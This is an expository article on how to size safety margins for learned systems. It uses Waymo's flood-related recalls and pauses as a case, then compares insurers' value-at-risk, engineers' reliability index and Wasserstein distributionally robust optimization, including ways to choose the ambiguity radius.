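# Setting the size of safety margins for learned systems

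## What a safety margin is and how three fields measure it

A safety margin is the gap that a designer deliberately leaves between the conditions a system will probably face and the conditions it can withstand. Engineers leave one when they make a beam stronger than the heaviest load they expect, as do insurers when they hold more money than they expect to pay out in claims. Systems that learn from data, such as the software that drives a car, also need margins because the conditions that produced their training data will not repeat exactly. Conservatism is the performance or money that a developer gives up in expected conditions to gain protection in worse ones. It is difficult to decide how much to give up.

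Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has had to make this decision repeatedly. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That day, Waymo tightened its limits on when and where its cars may drive, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

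The wider margin was still too small. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush, and floodwater held up several Waymo cars, one of which had to be recovered. Waymo stopped its Atlanta service for a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes this as part of a wider suspension of service. On 18 November, Waymo suspended Bay Area rides amid local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Five days later, in Thanksgiving week, it added margin in advance by pausing rides there because of a forecast, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported.

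Every pause costs fares and leaves riders to find another way home. Caution can also do harm on the road. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests a confirmation check before the car crosses. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while requests piled up and delays in answering some of them added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up the checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked well enough in smaller outages.

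### Distribution shift

Statisticians describe the source of a data set as a probability distribution, which gives the possible situations and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the system meets in use. Here X stands for the inputs, such as rainfall and camera images, and Y for the outcome, such as whether a road is passable. A shift can change how often each X occurs, which Y follows from a given X, or both.

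A change in the inputs alone is called covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule linking picture to label holds, but the pictures are unlike any in the training set. A driverless car faces the same kind of shift in a wet year, when flooded roads become more common but water of a given depth is as dangerous as before.

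The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, which researchers call concept shift or a Y|X shift. Carscoops reported that Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars for bad weather, but in Atlanta the rain fell so fast that a car was stuck before any alert went out. Software that had learned to expect no flooding without an alert would have been wrong that afternoon, even though its inputs looked ordinary. A developer could not tell from a single storm, or from the inputs alone, whether the relation between alerts and flooding had changed or had always been unreliable.

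Which kind of shift is common depends on the field. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), a study of 7,650 shifts between places in three tabular data sets, attributes the difference to missing variables. In computer vision, mostly the images change, because people label them consistently. Tables of facts about people omit variables that matter, so two workers with the same age and schooling may earn very different amounts in two regions for reasons nobody recorded. In such cases, the training data may contain little information about the new region.

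Concept shift is a serious obstacle to setting a margin. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest type of shift for any learning method, because the change comes from outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to *arbitrary* changes in the relation between inputs and labels. A developer can protect a system against changes up to some limit, but somebody has to choose that limit.

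The distinction between the two types is also unclear when the new inputs fall in a region that the training data did not cover, because there is no old relation to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of a Y|X shift fails in this case. The paper offers a repaired definition and ways to estimate both types of shift from finite samples, but developers usually lack samples from the new conditions before deployment.

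### Sampling error

A system can perform worse than expected even when the data distribution does not shift. A finite data set represents its source distribution imperfectly, so a decision tuned to one data set often does worse on another from the same source. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, call this effect the optimizer's curse. More data reduce the sampling error that causes it, but do not necessarily reduce a shift.

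Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, separate the two in one line of algebra. Suppose an analyst wants the average of some quantity in a target population, but the data come from a slightly different one. Then

error = (average in the data − average in the population sampled) + (average in the population sampled − average in the target)

The first bracket is sampling error, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The second bracket is the shift, which does not depend on n. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for the first. If a quantity has a standard deviation of 20, 25 observations give its average with a standard error of 4, and 400 observations reduce that to 1. If the sampled population's average is 10 below the target's, both estimates will be about 10 too low, and the larger data set will only narrow the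 confidence interval around the wrong value.

How much this matters depends on whether the sampling error or the shift is larger. If sampling error dominates, the analyst can ignore the shift. If the two are of similar size, widening the interval by a constant factor is enough, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler show how to estimate that factor by comparing several estimates of the same quantity. Their method treats shifts as random and symmetric, with no tendency towards the worst case. If the shift dominates, the factor would have to grow without limit as the sample size n grows. A developer with an enormous training set is probably in this position, because the large sample removes almost all the sampling error but not the shift.

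Many statistical guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the next case is equally likely to hold any rank among them. If 199 past years and the coming year are exchangeable, the coming year has a 1 in 200 chance of being the worst of the 200, whatever the distribution (ignoring ties). The assumption fails if there is a trend in the weather.

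### The tail quantile

Insurers and structural engineers were setting safety margins long before anyone trained a neural network, and a simple example can show how their measures compare. Suppose a system faces one load each year, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, in arbitrary units. The system has a fixed capacity c and fails when the load exceeds c. How large should c be?

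An insurer would start from the tail of the distribution, meaning its rare, bad end. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that will be exceeded with only a stated probability over a stated period. For a confidence level p,

VaR_p = the smallest ℓ for which P(loss ≤ ℓ) ≥ p

Solvency II, the European Union's regime for supervising insurers, sets p at 99.5% over one year. Boonen (2015), in *Solvency II Solvency Capital Requirement for life insurance companies*, explains this as a loss that an insurer should exceed only once in 200 years on average. Regulators chose that level as a matter of policy. For the yearly load, this level gives c = 100 + 2.576 × 20, or about 151.5. Roughly, an insurer would set aside 100 for expected claims and hold a margin of another 51.5 as capital.

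VaR marks where the worst years begin and contains no information about how bad they get. If every load in the worst half per cent of years became 1,000, VaR would stay at 151.5. Tail value-at-risk (TVaR), also called expected shortfall or CVaR, fills the gap by averaging over those years:

TVaR_p = E[loss | loss ≥ VaR_p]

This form holds for a continuous distribution. Under the normal distribution, TVaR at 99.5% is 2.89 standard deviations above the mean, so c would be about 157.8, compared with 1,000 in the altered example. The two measures give similar values for a normal load only because its tail is so thin, and Boonen points out that asset returns have fatter tails. The Swiss rules for insurers and the Basel III rules for banks use expected shortfall.

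### The reliability index

Structural engineers put the probability of failure on a different scale. With P_f for that probability and Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the reliability index is

β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f)

as Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, sets it out. A higher β means a safer structure. With a normal load and a fixed capacity, β is simply the number of standard deviations between the mean load and c. The Eurocodes, Europe's structural design standards, recommend β = 4.7 over one year for ordinary buildings, a figure that owes a good deal to past practice. That puts c at 100 + 4.7 × 20 = 194 and the yearly chance of failure at about 1.3 in a million. Real strength varies as well as load. If the capacity had a standard deviation of 10, independent of the load, its mean would have to rise to about 205.

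Most designers never calculate β. Instead, they multiply loads and divide strengths by numbers called partial factors, then compare the results. In Köhler's notation, the design load is E_d = γ_E × E_k and the design strength is R_d = R_k / γ_M, where E_k and R_k are standard reference values and the γ's are the factors. A design passes if R_d is at least E_d. Suppose a code's reference load is the level exceeded in one year in fifty, which is about 141 here. A load factor of 1.375 would then give a design load of 194, and the designer would not have to calculate a probability. Code committees choose the factors once for a whole class of structures, through a process called calibration, so that designs made with them reach a target.

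No one could check a chance of 1.3 in a million a year against a record of loads. The figure depends on the normal curve holding nearly five standard deviations from the mean. Köhler warns that risk in this sort of analysis is a property of the analysis and its assumptions, not an absolute property of the physical structure. The figure is best used to compare designs on a common scale.

Comparing 151.5 with 194 doesn't show which field has the right answer, because the two fields guard against different failures. Solvency II protects policyholders against an insurer that cannot pay, and its probability covers a whole company for a year. The structural target protects people from a collapse, and engineers usually apply it to a single component or a single way of failing. The number of exposed units also matters. A country with a million structures would lose 5,000 of them a year if each had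 a yearly failure chance of 1 in 200, but one or two at β = 4.7. The cost of extra capacity differs too. Köhler notes that the part of a building's cost that depends on its safety level is usually small beside the fixed costs, whereas an insurer has to find the whole of its extra capital.

### The Wasserstein radius

Both calculations assumed that the load is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. When the distribution itself is in doubt, researchers in optimization and machine learning measure the margin by how far the true distribution might be from a central one, usually the training data with equal weight on each observation.

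The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Adding 10 to every year's load produces a distribution at distance 10 from the original. So does leaving 99% of years alone and adding 1,000 to the rest. All the distributions within a distance ε of the central one form an ambiguity set, and ε is its radius. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) then picks the decision x whose expected loss is lowest under the worst distribution Q in the set:

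minimize over x: max { E_Q[loss(x)] : W(Q, P̂) ≤ ε }

where W is the Wasserstein distance and P̂ the central distribution. At ε = 0 the developer trusts the data completely. A larger ε buys more protection and more conservatism with it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn want the set to be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence and small enough to leave out pathological ones that would make decisions needlessly cautious.

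When the set contains the true distribution, the worst-case expected loss is an upper bound on the expected future loss. This bound is the certificate that comes with the decision. Coverage is how often the set contains the distribution actually encountered, and the error probability δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Coverage depends on the choice of distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that Kullback-Leibler divergence, a popular alternative, fails for continuous quantities. Every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler set around the data must put positive probability on each exact data point, which a continuous distribution never does, so the set never contains the true distribution.

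The radius can be put to work on the yearly load. Keep the insurer's tolerance of 1 in 200, but require it to hold for every distribution within ε of the normal one. To break the tolerance, a distribution has to lift half a per cent of years up to c. The cheapest years to lift are the worst ones, which already average 157.8, so for c well above that level the cost in Wasserstein distance is about 0.005 × (c − 157.8). The capacity is sufficient once this cost reaches ε, which gives

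c ≈ 157.8 + 200ε

A radius of 0.1 requires a capacity of about 178, and a radius of 0.18 requires about 194, the same as the structural target. A radius of 2 requires about 558, even though it is only a tenth of the load's standard deviation. If the developer knew that the shift would add 2 to every year's load, a capacity of 153.5 would be enough. Most of the difference between these two capacities comes from not knowing what form the shift will take, so even a small ε can greatly increase the required capacity.

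There are six main positions on how to choose a margin. A developer can pick a radius that covers the true distribution with stated confidence, tune the radius on held-out data (data kept back from training), or fix a tail probability by rule, as insurance regulators do. A developer can also follow structural codes in matching designs that have stood, weigh the cost of protection against the losses it prevents, or judge case by case, as the companies building the most capable AI models do. The positions differ on whether past data can show how far conditions will change, whether failures come from margins that were too small or that guarded against the wrong hazard, and whether to fix a margin in advance or adjust it as evidence arrives.

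## Choosing a radius that covers the true distribution

People who choose the radius by coverage want a margin with a guarantee that they can state in advance and others can check. A developer who adds 20% to a capacity because it feels safe can't say how much protection the addition gives. With the coverage approach, the developer publishes a bound on the average future loss before deployment, lists the assumptions behind it, and accepts a probability δ that the loss will exceed it. Critics can check the proof, dispute the assumptions, or count how often such bounds fail. If a company issues 200 bounds at δ = 0.05 and 40 fail, instead of about ten, at least one assumption is probably wrong.

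*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) explains that the guarantee also holds for every possible decision at once, which deals with the optimizer's curse. A developer can search thousands of designs and pick the one that looks best on the data, and the bound still holds for that design.

### The guarantee in three steps

Suppose the developer has N independent observations from an unknown distribution P, and each observation is a list of m numbers. The ambiguity set has the data, P̂_N, at its centre. Call the decision that solves the robust problem x̂_N and its certificate Ĵ_N. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn look for a radius that gives

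Pr{ E_P[loss(x̂_N)] ≤ Ĵ_N } ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the draw of the training data, since an unlucky data set can produce a certificate that is too low.

The first step is to bound how far a random data set falls from its source. They use a concentration inequality that Fournier and Guillin proved in 2015. For a radius of at most 1,

Pr{ W(P, P̂_N) ≥ ε } ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^max(m,2))

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. (The exponent on ε changes for a radius above 1, and m = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula.) The chance of a large gap falls exponentially as data accumulate.

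Next, they set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for the radius:

ε_N(δ) = ( log(c₁/δ) / (c₂ N) )^(1/max(m,2))

The radius depends on the error probability δ only through a logarithm, so it grows slowly as the required confidence rises. If c₁ and m were both 1, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 would increase the radius by about 60%.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the set of radius ε_N(δ) contains P. When it does, the expected loss of x̂_N under P cannot exceed Ĵ_N, because Ĵ_N is the maximum expected loss of x̂_N over all distributions in the set. This holds however the developer found x̂_N. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, the certificate falls to the best achievable loss as N grows, provided δ shrinks at a suitable rate.

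### Light tails

The constants depend on m and on how thin the tails of P are. The proof assumes that for some exponent a greater than 1,

A = E_P[ exp(‖ξ‖^a) ] is finite

where ξ is one observation and ‖ξ‖ is its size. The exponential grows so fast that the average stays finite only if very large observations are extremely rare. A normal distribution passes, with a = 1.5 for instance. A distribution whose tail falls off like a power of the load fails for every a, and statisticians often use such tails to model large insurance claims and floods.

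A record of past loads may give no sign of how large the radius needs to be. Suppose we change the yearly load example so that one year in 10,000 brings a load of 10 million, and the load in all other years is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The rare year adds about 1,000 to the long-run average. A record of 100 years has a 99% chance of missing it. If it does, the Wasserstein distance between the record and the true distribution is about 1,000, because a ten-thousandth of the probability mass has to move by 10 million.

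This load technically satisfies the assumption, as does any load with a maximum, but the constants must account for the rare year, so the formula gives an enormous radius. With a power-law tail, A is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn add that heavy tails are also a problem for ordinary averaging, because the sample average of a loss may not converge to the expected loss.

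The developer can't determine from the data whether the assumption holds or how large A is, because the part of the tail that matters lies beyond the largest observation. The guarantee therefore depends on the developer's judgement about rare events, which is made with little evidence but is at least explicit, so others can dispute it.

### The price of dimension

When each data point is a single load, m is 1 and the radius shrinks as N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. For m above 2, the radius shrinks as N^(−1/m), and halving it takes 2^m times as much data. That is 8 times as much for m = 3, 1,024 times for m = 10, and about 10^30 times for m = 100. A small photograph contains thousands of numbers, so its m is in the thousands.

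Points spread out quickly as dimensions are added. A million observations spaced evenly along a line leave tiny gaps, but in a ten-dimensional cube they form a grid with only about four points along each side, so most of the cube lies far from any observation. A sharper proof wouldn't help much, because if P has a density, the distance between P and the raw data shrinks no faster than N^(−1/m). A radius around the raw data that is large enough to cover the whole of P therefore can't shrink any faster either.

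Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say plainly that their radius gives over-conservative decisions in practice, and they offer three reasons:

- The constants that come out of the proof are larger than necessary, so the set misses P with a probability far below δ.
- Even when the set does miss P, the certificate may still be high enough.
- The formula ignores the training data, apart from how many observations there are.

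They recommend choosing the radius by resampling or cross-validation instead, and in their ten-asset portfolio experiment the radii that worked shrank roughly as N^(−1/2). A developer would also need to know A, a property of the unknown distribution, to work out the constants from the proof. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, conclude that the formula is not useful in practice.

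Power engineers ran into the same problem with a simpler formula. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric*, scheduled generators for a grid with uncertain wind and solar output. They avoided the dimension problem by looking at what their constraints depended on. The generators respond to the total forecast error, so however many wind farms feed the grid, each constraint involves only one or two random numbers. For the radius, they started from a published rule for quantities with a range of width D:

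ε = D √( 2 log(1/δ) / N )

This formula for the radius contains no unknown constants, but Chen and Paschalidis note that the theorem behind it assumes finitely many possible values. Duan and colleagues found it "overly conservative", with little advantage over methods that ignore probabilities. If the yearly load ranges from 0 to 300, then 100 years of data and δ = 0.05 give a radius of about 73, more than three times the load's standard deviation.

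They traced much of the excess to the width D, which is used in place of a smaller constant that depends on how widely the quantity usually varies. For the normal load, this constant is about three standard deviations, and using it reduces the radius to about 10. However, Duan and colleagues estimate the constant from the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the few most extreme observations. If the record happens to contain no extreme years, the radius will be too small, so the published confidence level is no longer strictly guaranteed.

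### Covering the best parameter

The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) stresses that covering P is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, and that the smallest radius that keeps the guarantee often shrinks much faster than N^(−1/m). One way to get a smaller radius is to require the set to cover less.

*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) introduced such a method. Many learning problems come down to finding a parameter θ, such as the coefficients of a regression, that minimizes an expected loss. Each distribution Q has its own best θ, at which the average slope of the loss is zero:

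E_Q[ ∇_θ loss(θ) ] = 0

Let θ* be the best parameter under the true distribution. Profile inference asks only that the set contain *some* distribution for which θ* is best. The profile function measures how far away the nearest one is:

R(θ) = min { W(Q, P̂_N) : E_Q[ ∇_θ loss(θ) ] = 0 }

The right radius is the level that R(θ*) stays below with probability 1 − δ.

The simplest case is estimating an average. With squared error as the loss, the best θ under Q is the mean of Q. The smallest change that moves the data's mean to a given value shifts every observation by the same amount, so R(θ*) is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. For the yearly load with N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 1.96 × 20/√100, or about 3.9, which is the half-width of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. With m quantities instead of one, R(θ*) is the distance between the list of sample means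 and the list of true means. It still shrinks as N^(−1/2), so halving the radius takes four times as much data for any m.

In general nobody knows θ*, so the method relies on a limit. As N grows, √N × R(θ*) approaches a random variable whose distribution mathematicians can describe. Chen and Paschalidis turn this into a recipe for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a list of inputs. The limiting variable still depends on unknown quantities, so they replace it with a larger one that doesn't depend on θ*:

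1. Estimate the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x, which is a matrix of their squares and cross-products. Draw random vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and this covariance, and find the length that a fraction 1 − δ of them stay below.
2. Divide that length by √N.

With ten uncorrelated inputs, each scaled to mean zero and standard deviation one, the length at δ = 0.05 is about 4.28. Ten thousand observations then give a radius of 0.043. The length grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs, which is much slower than 2^m.

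The recipe uses a distance that treats two cases with different labels as infinitely far apart, so the worst-case distribution can change the inputs but not the labels. The share of "yes" cases therefore stays the same as in the training data. If a developer fears that the same inputs will start to lead to different outcomes, the recipe offers protection only where moving the inputs would have a similar effect.

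Critics have objected that the theory is asymptotic. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) argues that applications need finite-sample bounds and derives some that avoid the curse of dimensionality. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits profile inference with the first radius rule that avoids this curse, and also seeks finite-sample results.

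Covering θ* doesn't by itself make the certificate an upper bound on future loss. A radius of 3.9 around 100 years of loads will usually include a distribution with the right average, but it may exclude every distribution with the right tail, which is what matters to a designer of flood defences. Profile inference is therefore better suited to estimating θ* than to guaranteeing a limit on losses.

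### Calibrating the radius on past cases

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, again covers the whole distribution, but without using the formula for the radius. The proof of the guarantee doesn't require the set to be centred on the raw data, so the centre can be a predictive model's forecast, as long as the true distribution lies within the stated radius of it with probability 1 − δ. If the forecast is always at least as close to the true distribution as the raw data are, it needs a radius no larger than the raw data would for the same confidence. If the forecast is at least as close in all but a fraction α of data sets, its radius is still no larger, provided the error probability allowed for the forecast rises from δ to δ + α.

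To find the radius, Guo uses conformal calibration, a way of setting thresholds by ranking past errors. In its simplest form, the developer collects K past episodes, such as earlier seasons or cities. For each one, the developer makes the forecast that would have been available at the time and records its distance from the distribution that followed. The radius is then the k-th smallest of the K distances, with

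k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the past episodes and the next one are exchangeable, the chance that the next distance is no larger than the k-th smallest past distance is at least k/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. With 39 episodes and δ = 0.05, the developer takes the 38th smallest distance. With fewer than 19, k would exceed K and the rule would give no finite radius.

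This needs no light-tail assumption and no unknown constants, but the distances are hard to measure because a past episode reveals only a sample of outcomes, not the distribution they came from. In ten dimensions, even a perfect forecast looks far from a sample of a hundred outcomes, so distances measured this way tend to be too large, and high dimension remains a problem. Guo's own experiments showed that calibration can improve reliability but does not automatically produce smaller radii or better decisions.

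Conformal methods usually have a more modest target, a single threshold. Suppose the developer has 20 past loads and only wants a capacity that next year's load will stay below with 95% probability. The 95% point of the record is the 19th smallest load, but the conformal rule takes the 20th, the largest. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two approaches correct the same estimate in different ways. Conformal prediction raises the *level*, moving further up the ranking, while the Wasserstein method keeps the level and adds an amount to the *value*.

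The data near the threshold determine which correction is more wasteful. Where past values lie close together, moving up one rank hardly changes the threshold. In a sparse tail, the next value may be much higher, making the conformal threshold higher than necessary. A well-chosen radius can avoid this, but a radius with a proven guarantee depends on properties of the unknown distribution, whereas the conformal rank depends only on K and δ. Long and colleagues find that both methods can give the same guarantee for the true distribution, and that the Wasserstein version also covers every other distribution in its set.

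They also distinguish two guarantees that are easy to confuse. The simple conformal rule holds on average over the possible records. With 20 past loads, the largest will exceed the next one with probability 20/21, or about 95%. But the developer has only one record, and the chance that its largest load is above the true 95% point is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To be 95% sure that it is, the developer would need 59 past loads. This stronger guarantee involves two probabilities, one for the next load and one for the record. Long and colleagues compare guarantees of this kind, and a regulator who has to approve one particular system would probably want one.

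### Making room for a shift

All these results concern sampling error, except where past episodes include shifts of their own. They assume that future data come from the same distribution as the training data.

The repair is simple to write down. Suppose the distribution in use, P_new, lies within a distance γ of P. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

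W(P_new, P̂_N) ≤ γ + ε_N(δ)

and a set with radius γ + ε_N(δ) keeps the guarantee. As in Jeong and Rothenhäusler's split, more data shrink only the sampling term. When Long and colleagues turn to shifts between calibration and use, they too assume a known budget γ. The theorem tells the developer how to use γ but gives no help in finding it. For a system with plenty of training data, γ is nearly the whole margin.

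### When the radius leaves the decision unchanged

Even a correct γ can lead to an unreasonable decision. Suppose the yearly load again has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the developer knows its distribution exactly, so there is no sampling error. Conditions then change, raising the mean to 110 and the standard deviation to 25. Matching years by rank turns the old distribution into the new one with the smallest average move, and it moves a load z standard deviations above the old mean by 10 + 5z. These moves average about 10.1 in size. Suppose the developer guesses this and sets ε = 10.1.

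The loss here is the overload, the amount by which the load exceeds the capacity c, or zero in years when it doesn't. We average it over all years, unlike insurers' expected shortfall, which averages losses over only the worst years. At c = 151.5, the insurer's 1-in-200 level, the average overload is about 0.03 under the old distribution and about 0.5 under the new one. The certificate is 10.1, about twenty times the true average under the new distribution.

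The gap comes from the distributions the set allows. If loads have no upper limit, then in the worst case almost every year is unchanged and one year in a million has a load 10.1 million higher. This uses up the whole radius and adds almost exactly 10.1 to the average overload. Making that year rarer and its load larger brings the increase closer to 10.1, but it never reaches 10.1. Whether the capacity is 200 or 500 makes no difference, because a load of 10 million far exceeds both.

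Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove the general rule. For a convex loss and unlimited support,

worst-case expected loss = average loss on the data + κε

where κ is the steepest slope of the loss. Chen and Paschalidis show that, whatever distribution sits at the centre, the expected loss can't rise by more than the steepest slope times the radius. For the overload, the slope is 1.

Now suppose the developer chooses the capacity c, and each unit of capacity costs 1 a year while each unit of overload costs 200. Without robustness, the developer minimizes c + 200 × (average overload) and should add capacity until the chance of exceeding it is 1 in 200, which gives c = 151.5. A radius of 10.1 raises the worst-case cost by 200 × 10.1, or about 2,020, at every capacity. Adding the same amount everywhere doesn't move the minimum, so the developer would still build 151.5, even with a radius of 1,000.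 Under the new distribution, the best capacity is 174.4.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn make this point about the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order papers before knowing the demand. Leftover papers and missed sales each cost a fixed amount per copy, so the steepest slope doesn't depend on the order, and the robust order is the same as the ordinary one at any radius. They suggest this could explain why decisions based on raw data do surprisingly well in such problems. The certificate is still valid and shows that costs could be high, but it gives the developer no extra protection.

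The radius affects the decision when the developer's choice changes the steepness of the loss. In logistic regression, larger coefficients make the predictions more sensitive to the inputs. The term κε then acts as a penalty on large coefficients, and a larger radius gives a more cautious model.

The capacity needed for the load also depends on how the developer states the goal. If the chance of exceeding c must stay below 1 in 200 for every distribution in the set, a radius of 10.1 requires a capacity of about 2,175. That is absurdly large, whereas the earlier goal gave a capacity that was too small, even though the correctly guessed shift was the same in both cases.

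A ceiling on the load helps less than one might hope. Suppose engineers know that the load can never exceed 300, and consider again the developer who weighs the cost of capacity against the cost of overload. The worst distribution now raises a share of the highest years to exactly 300. While that share is below 1 in 200, extra capacity costs more than it saves, so the developer still builds 151.5. Once the share passes 1 in 200, which happens at a radius of about 0.71, each extra unit of capacity up to 300 saves more than it costs, so the developer builds 300. The developer could arrive at 174.4 only at the exact radius where the switch occurs, because all capacities from 151.5 to 300 have the same worst-case cost there.

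## Choosing a radius by performance on held-out data

A developer can tune the radius like any other setting of a learning system. The developer holds back part of the data, uses the rest to make a decision with each of several radii, and keeps the radius whose decision gives the lowest loss on the held-out part. This requires no constants from a proof and no assumption about the tail. It also measures what matters to passengers and customers, which is the loss a decision causes them and not whether the ambiguity set contained the true distribution. A tuned radius depends on the loss, the decision and the data, while a radius from a concentration formula is the same for every decision.

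### The radius as a penalty

Developers already tune something very similar. Regularization means adding a penalty for extreme decisions to the average loss on the data, so that a model doesn't fit accidents of its sample. The weight on the penalty usually comes from validation. When the loss is convex and outcomes have no limits, the rule that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove gives the robust problem exactly this form:

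minimize over x: average loss on the data + ε × κ(x)

As before, κ(x) is the steepest slope of the loss under decision x. The radius is therefore the weight on a penalty for decisions whose loss can change sharply when outcomes change slightly.

In their test problem, an investor divides money among ten assets to minimize the average loss plus ten times the average loss in the worst fifth of cases. Each extra unit of loss in a bad case counts once towards the overall average and 10/0.2 = 50 times towards the tail term, or 51 times in total. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the ten returns, κ(x) is 51 times the largest share in any one asset. The penalty is therefore 51ε for an investor who puts everything into one asset and 5.1ε for one who splits the money equally. As ε grows, the penalty outweighs the data and the best portfolio moves towards equal shares.

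Tuning needs a radius that changes the decision. In the yearly load example, with capacity costing 1 a unit and overload 200, every radius gave a capacity of 151.5, so a validation test would have nothing to choose between. A different distance solves this problem. The type-2 Wasserstein distance squares each move before averaging and then takes the square root, which makes one enormous move much more expensive than many small ones. The worst distribution now raises the highest half per cent of years by about 14ε, and the best capacity is

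c = 151.5 + 7.07ε

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, prove a similar result for models that predict the level an outcome will stay below with a stated probability. With the ordinary distance, the radius acts only as a penalty on the model's coefficients. With type 2 and above, it also moves the intercept outwards, which adds a margin to every prediction. They simulated a 90% level with 30 inputs and 50 observations, where the true intercept was 6.4. The average estimate was 3.2 for ordinary regression, 4.4 for regression with a matching penalty, and 7.2 for the robust version. The robust intercept was slightly too high, but the loss at the 90% level penalizes predicting too low nine times as heavily as predicting too high, and the robust model had the lower loss on test data.

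### Holdout, cross-validation and the bootstrap

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe three procedures. The holdout method is the simplest:

1. List some candidate radii. They used zero and 27 values from 0.001 to 0.9.
2. Split the data into a training set and a validation set, for example 80% and 20%.
3. Solve the robust problem on the training set once for each radius.
4. Work out the average loss of each decision on the validation set, and keep the radius and decision with the lowest.

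A single split wastes data, and the radius it produces depends partly on which observations happen to be held out. With 30 observations, the validation set has six, and the worst fifth of six is about one observation. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k parts and runs the holdout method k times, using a different part for validation each time. The developer then averages the k chosen radii and uses that average to solve the problem again on all the data. This takes about k times as much computing. In the portfolio experiments, cross-validation with k = 5 gave slightly lower losses and a considerably more reliable certificate than a single holdout.

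Both methods look for the lowest loss. The bootstrap procedure looks for a certificate that holds with a chosen probability 1 − δ:

1. Draw k new data sets of size N from the original data, with replacement. Each leaves out roughly a third of the observations, which become its validation set.
2. For every new data set and every radius, solve the robust problem. Record the certificate and the decision's loss on the validation set.
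3. Choose the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds the validation loss in at least (1 − δ)k of the data sets. With k = 50 and δ = 0.1, that means 45 of them.
4. Solve the problem on the original data with that radius.

When Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn aimed for reliabilities of 90% and 75%, they got noticeably higher ones, which they suspect is because the resampled data sets overlap. Xu and Burer used repeated random splits for the same purpose in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value* (2017) and reached their target confidence levels. A radius found on one data set also worked for others of the same size, so a developer who solves the same problem many times may not have to repeat the search.

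Long and colleagues point out that when the radius is chosen by a heuristic such as the bootstrap, the high-probability guarantee of covering the true distribution no longer follows. The developer instead has an estimate of how often the certificate holds, based on the same limited data as the decision.

### The ten-asset experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested these procedures on a simulated market of ten assets. Each asset's return was the sum of a random factor common to all the assets and another specific to that asset. Average returns ran from 3% for the safest asset to 30% for the riskiest. They drew data sets of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, and repeated each simulation 200 times. Because they had chosen the distribution, they could calculate the true loss of every portfolio and check how often the certificate was at least that high.

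As the radius increased from zero, the average true loss fell until the radius reached a critical value, then rose. At very large radii, the portfolios converged on equal shares, as the penalty implies. The certificate's reliability never fell as the radius grew, and it rose sharply towards 1 near that critical value. These patterns appeared in every simulation, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could not prove that performance should peak just as reliability approaches 1.

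A developer who tunes the radius for performance may not get a reliable certificate, even when the critical radius would provide both, because the developer has to estimate that radius from noisy validation losses. The loss curve is usually almost flat around its lowest point, while the reliability curve is steep there, so a radius slightly below the critical one may reduce performance very little but reliability a lot. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that tuning for performance can sacrifice reliability, and they offer the bootstrap for developers who need the certificate to hold.

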